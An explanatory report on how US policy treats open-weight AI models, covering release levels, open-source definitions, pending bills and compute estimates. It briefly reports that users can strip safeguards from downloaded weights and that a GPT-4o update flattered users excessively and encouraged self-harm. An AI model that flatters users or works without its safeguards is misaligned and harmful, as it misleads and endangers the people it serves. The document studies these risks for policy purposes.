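# Open-Weight Frontier Models in US Policy: Proposed Restrictions and How the Largest Open Models Are Defined

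## What open-weight models are and why publishing them is a policy question

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download and run. Alibaba, Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all published models this way. The public can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through a service its developer controls. Since 2023, American officials and legislators have argued over whether the government should restrict the publication of weights, and if so, for which models. Much of that argument is about what a developer gives away by publishing weights and what it can no longer do afterwards.

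### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers in those steps. During training, a computer runs the model on a huge number of examples and adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to what the developer wants. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the Commerce Department's telecommunications office, counts those examples in trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

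Training a model produces a file of weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of these two open-weight models took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train, and the finished model, with 116.8 billion weights, fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, estimates that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, while copying the file costs next to nothing.

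Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further. This process, called fine-tuning, uses a much smaller set of new examples to adapt the model to uses such as a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. Fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch, and NTIA expected that difference to grow. In distillation, by contrast, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Because this requires only outputs, a rival can also distil a closed model, which is how the technique became part of the US dispute over Chinese models in 2026.

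Simon Willison, a software developer, describes running a downloaded model in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (Willison, 2026). Willison downloaded a 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba as a 17-gigabyte file and opened it on a high-end laptop in a desktop program called LM Studio. The model ran offline, without using Alibaba's servers, and a single request produced a working web page that draws labelled boxes around objects in a photograph. It was slower than a hosted model, generating 15 to 30 tokens a second on the laptop, against 74 for OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.6 Sol. One drawing of a pelican on a bicycle took 21 minutes at the model's default setting.

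Some open-weight models are too large to run at home. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, total about 1.56 terabytes according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, roughly ninety times the size of Willison's 17-gigabyte file. Anyone may download them, but most users will have to rent the machines to run them. As NTIA pointed out, large and heavily used models tend to sit in commercial data centres. A legal order is much easier to enforce against a data centre's operator than against someone running a small model on a laptop.

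### Degrees of release

There are several steps between keeping a model secret and making it fully public. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar scale with seven. The table uses the seven-level scale, with Solaiman's example for the last level. An API lets other people's software send requests to a model.

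| Form of release | What outsiders can do | Whose computers run it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Developer's | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use it through one app or website | Developer's | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Build it into their own software | Developer's | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Adapt it, within the limits of the service | Developer's | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
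| Open weights | Download, run and modify it | User's choice | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Study the training as well | User's choice | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, with no limits on use | User's choice | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

The main distinction for safety and law is between offering a model through an API and letting people download it, because a downloaded model no longer has to run on the developer's machines. Finer distinctions between degrees of openness are less settled. Solaiman counted BLOOM, a multilingual model from a community of over 1,000 researchers, as fully open, while the *International AI Safety Report* puts BLOOM one step lower because its licence restricts use.

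### What changes once the weights are out

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists ways a company can control a model it hosts. The company can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, improve the safeguards or shut the model down. It can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was being downloaded more than three million times a month, OpenAI could have stopped offering the file and released a better one,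 but every existing copy would have kept working. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card for gpt-oss-120b that it could not add protections later or revoke access.

Platforms where developers post models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take a file down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that this deters casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Some developers bypass the platforms from the start. For example, the French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

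Users can also remove the safeguards that a developer built into published weights. People get around the safeguards of closed models too, as NTIA noted, so the difference is one of degree, but the developer of a closed model can at least respond. The developer of an open model can partly make up for this by embedding a fingerprint in the weights to help trace modified versions, or by monitoring its hosted models for abuse and inferring what people may be doing with downloaded ones. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), such methods catch some kinds of misuse, but developers still cannot see most use.

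This makes the developer's work before release very important, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also makes this point. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned a private copy as an attacker might and concluded that even this version fell short of the company's "High" threshold for biological, chemical and cyber capability. The test is sensible, but it is also a prediction of what others will be able to do with the model over the following years, and OpenAI cannot recall the published weights if that prediction is wrong.

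The same properties also benefit users. A hospital or a bank can run a model on its own machines, so no outside provider sees its prompts or data. The developer can't withdraw or alter a copy that a user has built a product on. Outsiders can also study the model itself. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Having more people examine a model makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find a flaw.

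Open models can also save users money. In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, a commentary for the Wilson Center, Frank reports that one American founder cut a personal AI bill from $800 a month to nothing, and that the start-up Lindy replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with an open model from DeepSeek. The founder's figure presumably excludes the computer and electricity, and few people could run a model the size of Kimi K3 on their own computers. A firm with heavy, routine use may still save a lot.

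The case for treating publication as a public matter is that one company makes a decision for everyone and cannot reverse it. Whether this justifies restrictions depends on the marginal risk, which is the danger that publication adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already pose. People disagree sharply about its size. Frank argues that a lack of laboratory access, materials and practical skill holds back biological weapons far more than a lack of text does, and that foreign open models would stay available even if the US government restricted American ones. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* proposes deciding by capability, with open weights for less capable systems but not for the most powerful. The question has become more pressing as the gap in capability between open and closed models has narrowed. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the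 best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones.

### Where a government could act

A government can intervene as early as training, by demanding reports or tests from anyone who trains a very large model or by limiting the supply of the chips needed. At release it can require testing, impose a delay or forbid publication. This is the last point at which a rule can cover every copy, because the developer still holds them all. Later it can put pressure on the platforms and data centres that host the files, or punish harmful use whatever model was involved. Frank favours something close to punishing harmful use, with stronger biosecurity controls in place of limits on models. A government can also decide which models its agencies buy, and use trade law to control exports of chips or weights and to sanction foreign developers. It may also hold off on restrictions. NTIA's *Policy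 Approaches and Recommendations* weighed restriction against two alternatives, monitoring the field while preparing to act, and promoting openness.

At whichever point it acts, the government has to write down which models it means, and so has to answer two questions.

A rule could define an open model by its licence, by whether the developer offers a download, or by whether the public can actually get the file, and the same model can be open under one test but not another. A rule could also define a large or advanced model in several ways. It could count total parameters, active parameters (those used to process any one token), or training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has 116.8 billion total parameters but only 5.1 billion active ones. None of these figures directly measures what a model can do.

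### GPT-2 and LLaMA

Both questions came up before any American rule on the subject existed. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs. The company said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full weights, the dataset and the training code because it feared people would use the model to write fake news and spam and to impersonate others. It published a much smaller version instead. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers called this a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt.

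OpenAI then adopted what it called staged release. It had released a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in February, and it followed this with versions of 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model in November. Between the stages, outside partners studied the risks. A team at Cornell found that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the previous version, and OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to release the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

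The delay allowed nine months of study and could hardly have allowed much more, because other developers were catching up. OpenAI had conceded at the outset that some of them could reproduce its work. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had done so, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Size also proved a poor long-term guide to danger. The model that seemed too risky to publish in February 2019 had about one-eighteenth as many parameters as the one on Willison's laptop.

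After GPT-2, large companies mostly kept their strongest language models behind APIs or entirely in-house, as Solaiman found in a survey of releases up to 2022. Meta took a middle course with LLaMA, a family of models from 7 to 65 billion parameters. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), published on 24 February, offered the weights to researchers, who had to apply case by case and accept a noncommercial licence. Meta argued that restricted access kept outsiders from understanding such models and correcting their faults. The accompanying paper, *LLaMA* (2023), reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most tests at less than a tenth of the size.

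Solaiman had warned that same month that vetting users is an unreliable way to control access to a downloadable model, since the developer cannot see whether approved users pass the file on. Meta's vetting prevented a public leak for about a week. On 3 March, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, someone posted the weights to the forum 4chan as a torrent, a link for peer-to-peer download. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Meta defended its release approach and got GitHub to act against at least one copy on copyright grounds, but the file was already circulating.

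LLaMA's licence restricted it to research, but after the weights leaked, anyone could get them. A rule for open models based on licence terms would not have covered LLaMA, while one based on availability would have held Meta responsible for someone else's leak.

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, thought Meta was responsible in any case. In a U.S. Senate letter (2023) of 6 June, they told its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company should have foreseen the spread of the weights, given how little it had done to prevent it. They acknowledged that open models help research, security and competition, but noted that LLaMA would write a message pretending to be from someone's son and begging for money, which ChatGPT refused to do, and that bad actors would now have the model permanently. They asked what risk assessment Meta had made, how many researchers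 it had approved and whether it had considered offering an API instead. Their sixth question was whether Meta had any policy for withholding a model based on its capabilities or its parameter count, two measures that legislators would later have to choose between.

The letter had no legal force, but some people took it as a threat. The R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* quotes Adam Thierer, an analyst at the think tank, on the "politics of intimidation." Meta did not retreat, and within weeks VentureBeat reported that the company was preparing a version for commercial use. Llama 2 followed.

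## What counts as open source in AI

Meta called Llama 2 open source when it released the model in July 2023. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that has kept the accepted definition of open-source software since 1998, objected that the licence barred some uses and made very large companies ask Meta's permission. But the Initiative had no definition for AI at the time. Whether software is open source depends mostly on whether its source code comes with a free licence. A language model has weights, code that trained them, code that runs them and training data, and a developer can release any of these without the rest.

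### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition begins with four freedoms adapted from the Free Software Foundation's definition of free software. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose "without having to ask for permission", to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes.

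Permission alone is of little use to someone who lacks the materials. A programmer who wants to change a program needs its source code, because the compiled file that a computer runs is almost unreadable. The definition asks for the equivalent in machine learning, and requires three things:

- **Parameters.** The developer releases the weights, on terms that the Initiative approves.
- **Code.** The developer releases the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that filtered the data, under an approved open-source licence.
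- **Data information.** The developer describes the training data in enough detail that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

Data information must cover all the training data, including any that the developer cannot share. It must explain where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list every publicly available dataset and where to find it, and every dataset that a third party will supply, even for a fee.

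Under the definition, developers can call weights "Open Source weights" only if they also release the code and data information behind them. But InfoQ (2024) noted that the definition does not prescribe a particular licensing mechanism for weights, because the law has not settled how copyright applies to them.

The Initiative has not replaced this text. Its page *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* still carried that version number in August 2026.

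### Whether the training data should be public

Many free-software advocates thought the definition too weak because a developer can satisfy it without releasing the training data. They compare the weights to a compiled program and the data to its source code. Someone with the weights and a description of the data can fine-tune the model but cannot check whether the description is true or whether a particular book or patient's notes were used, and cannot remove such material and retrain the model. The Free Software Foundation, whose four freedoms the Initiative had borrowed, said in October 2024 that it would not call a machine-learning application free unless the training data gave users the same freedoms.

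The main reply is that some training data can't lawfully be published. Slides from an OSPO Alliance (2025) session on the definition sum this up as "We want medical Open Source AI". A hospital can train a model on patient records but can't publish the records, so requiring the data would permanently exclude such models. The slides also list "the actual dataset, when allowed" among the requirements, which is stricter than the definition itself. For public data, the definition only requires developers to say where it can be found. OpenForum Europe, a think tank that supports the definition, argues that data information gives users what they need to understand a model, for example to look for unwanted bias.

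The Free Software Foundation had also considered the medical case. It accepted that a developer could have good moral reasons to withhold patient records, and that using the resulting model could be justified, but it would still call the model nonfree. The two sides therefore largely agree on what the hospital should do, but disagree about what to call its model.

The medical case also fits poorly with the Initiative's own test, because a skilled person without patient records cannot build an equivalent system, however good the description, although another hospital with similar records might. The argument also has little bearing on the models that concern American legislators, which companies train largely on web pages, books and code. Companies withhold that data mainly to protect a commercial advantage or to avoid copyright suits. Most of them do not meet even the Initiative's supposedly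 weak requirement, a full account of the data with its sources.

### Grades of openness

The Model Openness Framework from the Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open-source projects, instead sorts models into three classes by how much the developer has released. Each class requires everything the previous one does. Matt White and colleagues published the framework in 2024.

| Class | What the developer releases |
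|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, and cards describing the model and its data |
| II, Open Tooling | Also the code for training, running and evaluating the model, with supporting libraries |
| I, Open Science | Also the training datasets, the code that processed them, checkpoints from during training and a research paper |

The weights, code and documents must all have open licences, so a developer cannot make up for a restrictive licence by releasing more material. According to Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward*, the Initiative based its own list of components on work by the Linux Foundation and Mozilla. The Initiative's definition would fall between Classes II and I because it requires the data-processing code but not the datasets.

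OpenForum Europe rejects grading, describing openness as "a question to which we give a yes or no answer", and warns that blurring the answer would disrupt open innovation. This is a good argument for a start-up that wants to know whether it can build on a model without hiring a lawyer. It is weaker for a legislature because, although an exemption also needs a yes or no, laws exempt open models for different reasons. A law meant to expose training data could reasonably exempt only Class I, while one meant to help small developers could exempt models down to Class III. The framework's practical weakness is that it relies largely on what developers report about their own models.

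### The EU exemption

The European Union has already put an open-source exemption into law. Under its AI Act of 2024, companies that provide general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53 lifts the first two duties for an open-source model if it meets these conditions:

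- The licence "allows for the access, usage, modification, and distribution of the model".
- The weights, and information on the model's architecture and use, are public.
- The model does not pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

A provider outside the EU whose model qualifies also does not have to appoint a representative there. Under the Act's recitals, a model offered for a price does not qualify.

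Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a licence fails the licence condition if it limits the model to research or noncommercial use, restricts use above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. A licence may still require credit to the original developer. The EU is about as strict as the Open Source Initiative on licences but asks for far less on everything else, since a developer can keep both the training code and the data secret. Exempt models still need the copyright policy and the summary of training content, which partly makes up for the looser requirements.

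### Two bills in Congress

American companies have asked for federal transparency rules to replace a growing number of state ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, proposed federal rules in the House on 26 March 2026, joined by Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Sara Jacobs. Their *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094) would direct the Federal Trade Commission to make companies disclose how they train and test their models.

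The rules would apply to any company that provided a model meeting at least one of four criteria: strong performance at tasks that could seriously threaten security, public health or similar interests; more than 10 million monthly users; more than 10 million monthly downloads; or more than 10^26 operations of training compute. The company would have to disclose, among other things, the sources and composition of its training data, the computing power it used, and the model's results on tests in areas such as weapons and cybersecurity.

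The exemption is one sentence long: "A fully open-source model is exempt from the regulations promulgated by the Commission". The bill does not explain "fully open-source", which is not among the eleven terms in its definitions section, though "minor" and "senior" are. The drafting is rough elsewhere too. One clause lets the FTC update a threshold for "monthly output instances", but the bill sets no such threshold.

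The gap matters because people in the industry use "open" much more loosely than the Initiative does. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter in favour of open models, describes open-weight models as ones that "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". A model can fit this description even if its training data and code are secret. The letter does not call such models open source, but many companies do.

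The other bill sorts models by nationality. Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, H.R. 10152, on 27 August 2026. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities* gives its official title, which is to support "the adoption and use of American open artificial intelligence models". The bill would have the Commerce Department promote "qualified" open models and compare them with those of foreign adversaries. Evans's office explains in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026) that qualified models are "those developed and made available by U.S. persons". Models from "covered nations", or from entities those nations control, do not qualify. US defence procurement law defines "covered nations" as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

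This description sets no requirements for licence, code or data. Apart from the word "open", nothing in it excludes a closed American model, since a company that sells access through an API has also developed a model and made it available. The nationality requirement also excludes models from allied countries, such as those from France's Mistral, however permissive their licences.

### Five models and their licences

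Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 under its Community License. Companies can use the model commercially for free unless their products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release. The handful of companies above that limit need a separate licence, "which Meta may grant to you in its sole discretion". A company that passes the limit later does not need one. The licence also requires products to display "Built with Llama", and a use policy prohibits uses such as weapons development. Meta published the weights and a long technical paper but not the training data. The OSPO Alliance slides list Llama among the models that do not comply with the Initiative's definition.

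OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. Individuals and companies of any size can use, change and sell the model. But OpenAI did not release the training code or data. In the model card, it disclosed little more about the data than that it was text, ran to trillions of tokens, and focused on science, programming and general knowledge.

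Moonshot AI wrote its own licence for Kimi K3. The text, on the *Kimi-K3* Hugging Face page, begins with the broad permissions of the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence, and then sets two limits.

One limit applies to businesses that sell access to language models and let customers control the inputs, settings or training data. If such a business and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any twelve months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for "any commercial purpose". The figure covers all the group's revenue, not just what it earns from K3. Interconnected, a newsletter, calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it. The other, milder limit requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to prominently display the name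 "Kimi K3".

Neither limit applies to purely internal use, or to anyone who uses K3 through Moonshot or a partner it has certified. A bank could run K3 for its own staff without permission. An airline could build it into a booking assistant and would at most have to show the name. But a large cloud company could not offer K3 to customers on its own terms, in competition with Moonshot.

Kimi K2's July 2025 licence added only the display requirement to the MIT text, as Willison (2026) pointed out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. K2 therefore had a fair claim to the EU exemption, because the Commission accepts licences that require credit. Both models are free to download, but K3's licence fails the EU test because one new paragraph requires some companies to get a separate commercial agreement.

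The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, makes the Olmo models as a fully open alternative. Olmo 3.1 32B, from December 2025, has an Apache 2.0 licence, and the institute also published its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The OSPO Alliance slides list earlier Olmo models as examples of open-source AI. They also list BLOOM, although its licence restricts how it can be used. This seems to conflict with the freedom to use a system for any purpose, and suggests that even the definition's supporters do not always apply it strictly.

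Claude Fable 5.2 is the closed model in the comparison. Anthropic offers no download, so it should fail every test.

| Model | Open Source Initiative | Model Openness Framework | EU exemption | "Fully open-source" (H.R. 8094) | "Qualified" (H.R. 10152) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | No: licence and data | None | No: licence and compute | Only on a loose reading | Yes, if its licence counts as open |
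| gpt-oss-120b | No: code and data | Class III at best | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | No: licence | None | No: licence | Only on a loose reading | No: Chinese developer |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Yes | Class I | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | None | No | No | No: closed |

gpt-oss-120b meets Class III only if an assessor accepts OpenAI's brief remarks about the data as a data card. Its EU exemption depends on compute, which OpenAI's figure of 2.1 million H100 chip-hours helps to estimate. Even if the chips had run at their full rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic the whole time, they would have performed about 7.5 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU limit. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B, so that model would not be exempt even under a qualifying licence.

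### What gpt-oss-120b would gain from the label

The same model, gpt-oss-120b, shows how much the missing definition in H.R. 8094 could matter. On its own, it might fall outside the bill. Casper and colleagues reported about three million monthly downloads, well short of 10 million, and its training compute is far below 10^26. But the bill covers companies, and ChatGPT's users alone would be enough to bring OpenAI under it. The FTC's rules would then require information on "each foundation model provided by the entity", including gpt-oss-120b.

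If "fully open-source" means free weights under an open-source licence, OpenAI would not have to release anything more about gpt-oss-120b. The Open Source Initiative's definition would require the company to describe the source and contents of the model's training data, which it has so far chosen not to do in any detail.

The stricter reading is more consistent with the bill. The word "fully" must exclude something. The bill also uses monthly downloads as a test for covering a company, and that test would have little effect if every downloadable model were exempt. It would also make no sense for a law about disclosing training data to exempt a developer that keeps its data secret. A developer that meets the Initiative's definition has already published most of the information about its data that the bill calls for. But an exempt developer could still withhold safety test results and procedures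 for handling incidents, which the bill calls for and the Initiative does not require.

Exempting gpt-oss-120b on the loose reading would also affect companies that adapt it. Under the bill, a covered company that builds on another covered company's model can link to the original developer's disclosures and report only its own changes. If gpt-oss-120b were exempt, there might be no disclosures to link to, and a company that adapted it could hardly describe training data it had never seen.

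A federal programme reportedly already uses the looser definition. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported in August that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review of new frontier models excludes open-weight models made by US companies. Under that rule, gpt-oss-120b would qualify for exclusion because its weights are public and its developer is American, regardless of its data.

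## How the largest open model is measured

A rule for the largest open models needs a measure of size as well as a definition of "open". Size can be measured by total parameters, active parameters (those used for any one token), training compute, or tested capability, meaning how well the model does on a set of tasks. Which model is largest depends on the measure. Legislators' real concern is capability, but it is the hardest of the four to measure because the ranking changes with the choice of tasks.

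### Total and active parameters

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which uses every weight to process every token, so its total and active parameter counts are the same. Most of the largest open models now have a mixture-of-experts design. The developer splits much of the network into blocks called experts, and a small routing component picks a few for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Moonshot AI lists its total parameters as 2.8 trillion and its active parameters as 104 billion, less than 4% of the total.

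Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, since the router may send a token to any expert and all of them have to be loaded. Active parameters determine how much arithmetic each token takes, and therefore account for most of the cost of running the model. K3 does about twenty times as much arithmetic per token as gpt-oss-120b, which has 5.1 billion active parameters.

File size is a poor substitute for either count. K3's 1.56 terabytes average about four and a half bits per weight, and the same weights at the older standard of 16 bits would fill 5.6 terabytes. Active parameters can also be hard to estimate before a model's weights are published. After Moonshot announced K3 in July 2026 but before it released the weights, one outside estimate was 50 billion, about half the real number.

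### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate of training compute is C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

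For two well-documented open models from 2024, the sums are:

- **Llama 3.1 405B:** 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations
- **DeepSeek-V3:** 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

The Llama result matches the figure Meta reported, and the DeepSeek result matches the figure in the database of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. DeepSeek-V3 is the larger model by total parameters, with 671 billion, but DeepSeek trained it with less than a tenth of the compute Meta used for Llama. Using total parameters in the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25 for DeepSeek-V3, which is eighteen times too high and would make DeepSeek's compute appear larger than Meta's.

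The formula works well when a developer trains a model once on a known quantity of text, but developers now do much more than that. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever worked. The model may generate a huge number of tokens and learn from only some of them, so there is no single D to put into the formula.

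DeepSeek R1 shows how much this later training can matter. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, with the same 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters (*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, 2026). Epoch AI puts the May 2025 version of R1 at 4.0 × 10^24 operations, about 20% more than V3. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, V3 gets 133 and R1 gets 142. Some of that improvement comes from R1 reasoning at length before it answers. Training totals don't include the compute for this reasoning because R1 uses it after training.

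Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the more recent Kimi K3.1 Pro as K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", but gives no figure for the increase. The two models have the same parameter counts and the same 6ND estimate for their original training.

When a developer trains a model on synthetic data written by another model, 6ND counts the operations for training on that text but not for generating it. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a large synthetic-data pipeline for K3's predecessor. For K3, Moonshot trained nine teacher models and then distilled them into one. A law with a compute threshold would have to specify whether the compute used to train the teachers counts towards K3's total.

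Developers often don't publish the numbers that the 6ND formula needs. OpenAI said only that it trained gpt-oss-120b on trillions of tokens. If that meant 15 to 30 trillion, the formula would give between 5 × 10^23 and 9 × 10^23 operations. Epoch AI estimates 4.9 × 10^24, at least five times as much. Under the formula, that would require about 160 trillion tokens, ten times what Meta used for Llama. Outsiders can't tell whether heavy reinforcement learning explains most of the difference or Epoch AI's estimate is too high.

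Even an exact count of training operations would be a poor measure of how well the developer used its compute. Moonshot reports that K3 has about 2.5 times the training efficiency of K2. An operation count would not capture that gain, which is one reason people object to compute thresholds.

### Size figures for the five test models

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute (operations) | Basis for the compute figure |
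|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Meta's own figure |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.9 × 10^24 (range 5 × 10^23 to 7.5 × 10^24) | Epoch AI; range from assumed tokens and from chip-hours |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1.0 × 10^25 to 3.1 × 10^25 | 6ND with 15.5 to 50 trillion tokens assumed |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | About 1.1 × 10^24 | 6ND with 6 trillion tokens assumed |
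| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not public | Not public | Probably above 10^26 | A guess from older closed models |

The low figure for K3 applies if Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did K2. The high figure applies if Moonshot kept K2's ratio of about 480 training tokens per active parameter. Neither figure includes reinforcement learning. The actual total could exceed the high figure, because developers have been raising that ratio, by about threefold a year between 2022 and mid-2025 according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Still, K3 very likely falls below the H.R. 8094 threshold of 10^26 operations, because reaching it would have taken about 160 trillion tokens.

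There is almost no evidence from which to estimate Claude Fable 5.2's training compute. Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5.0 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, and labels both estimates speculative. They differ by a factor of almost eight, even though the two models came out within a month of each other in mid-2025. Fable 5.2 is more than a year newer, so a figure above 10^26 seems likely, but I would not want a legal duty to depend on it.

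### The leading open models in late 2026

Kimi K3 was the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's announcement. The company published the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The table lists selected models from Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* as of 20 November 2026. Artificial Analysis is a company that runs its own tests on models. Its Progress Index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test difficulty and model ability together.

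| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 341 |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 318 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 1 trillion | 42 billion | 321 |
| Hy4 | Tencent | 774 billion | 50 billion | 327 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 753 billion | 40 billion | 323 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 552 billion | 16 billion | 324 |
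| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba | 180 billion | 6 billion | 320 |

K3.1 Pro ranks first in both total parameters and general capability. Among the models below it, size is a poor guide to capability. For example, Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter model scores slightly lower than the company's Flash-Next, which has a thirteenth as many parameters.

Llama 3.1 405B has far more active parameters than any of these models, and almost four times as many as K3.1 Pro, but Meta released it in July 2024 and it is far from the most capable. Tele-FLM-1T, a dense model published by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has even more, with a trillion parameters, but few people use it.

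Llama probably leads on training compute too. K3 would have needed about 61 trillion training tokens to match Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Alibaba's largest model would come to about 2.1 × 10^25 if the company trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the number implied by Epoch AI's estimate for an earlier Qwen model. K3.1 Pro might have overtaken Llama through reinforcement learning. If K3's training compute was at the top of its range, 23% more would have been enough, which is not much more than the increase from DeepSeek-V3 to R1. If it was at the bottom, Moonshot would have had to use nearly three times as much compute for the extra training as for the original run.

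K3.1 Pro's lead in capability is clearer, though it depends on the test. Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations in areas such as office work, coding and science. The Chinese edition of its comparison page, *开放权重模型比较*, listed K3.1 Pro at 46 in mid-November, followed among open models by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 33. The best American open model was Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, at 31. In cybersecurity, however, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models in October, shortly before K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

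A developer can also move a model up these rankings without changing its size. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three weeks of extra training raised Large 4's scores in coding and cyber defence before the French company Mistral released the weights. Which open model leads has mattered legally in the United States since January 2025, when an export rule referred to the most advanced open-weight model.

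### How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates from 2026 put the best open models about three to eight months behind the best closed ones. In an older comparison on private tests, the gap was up to ten months.

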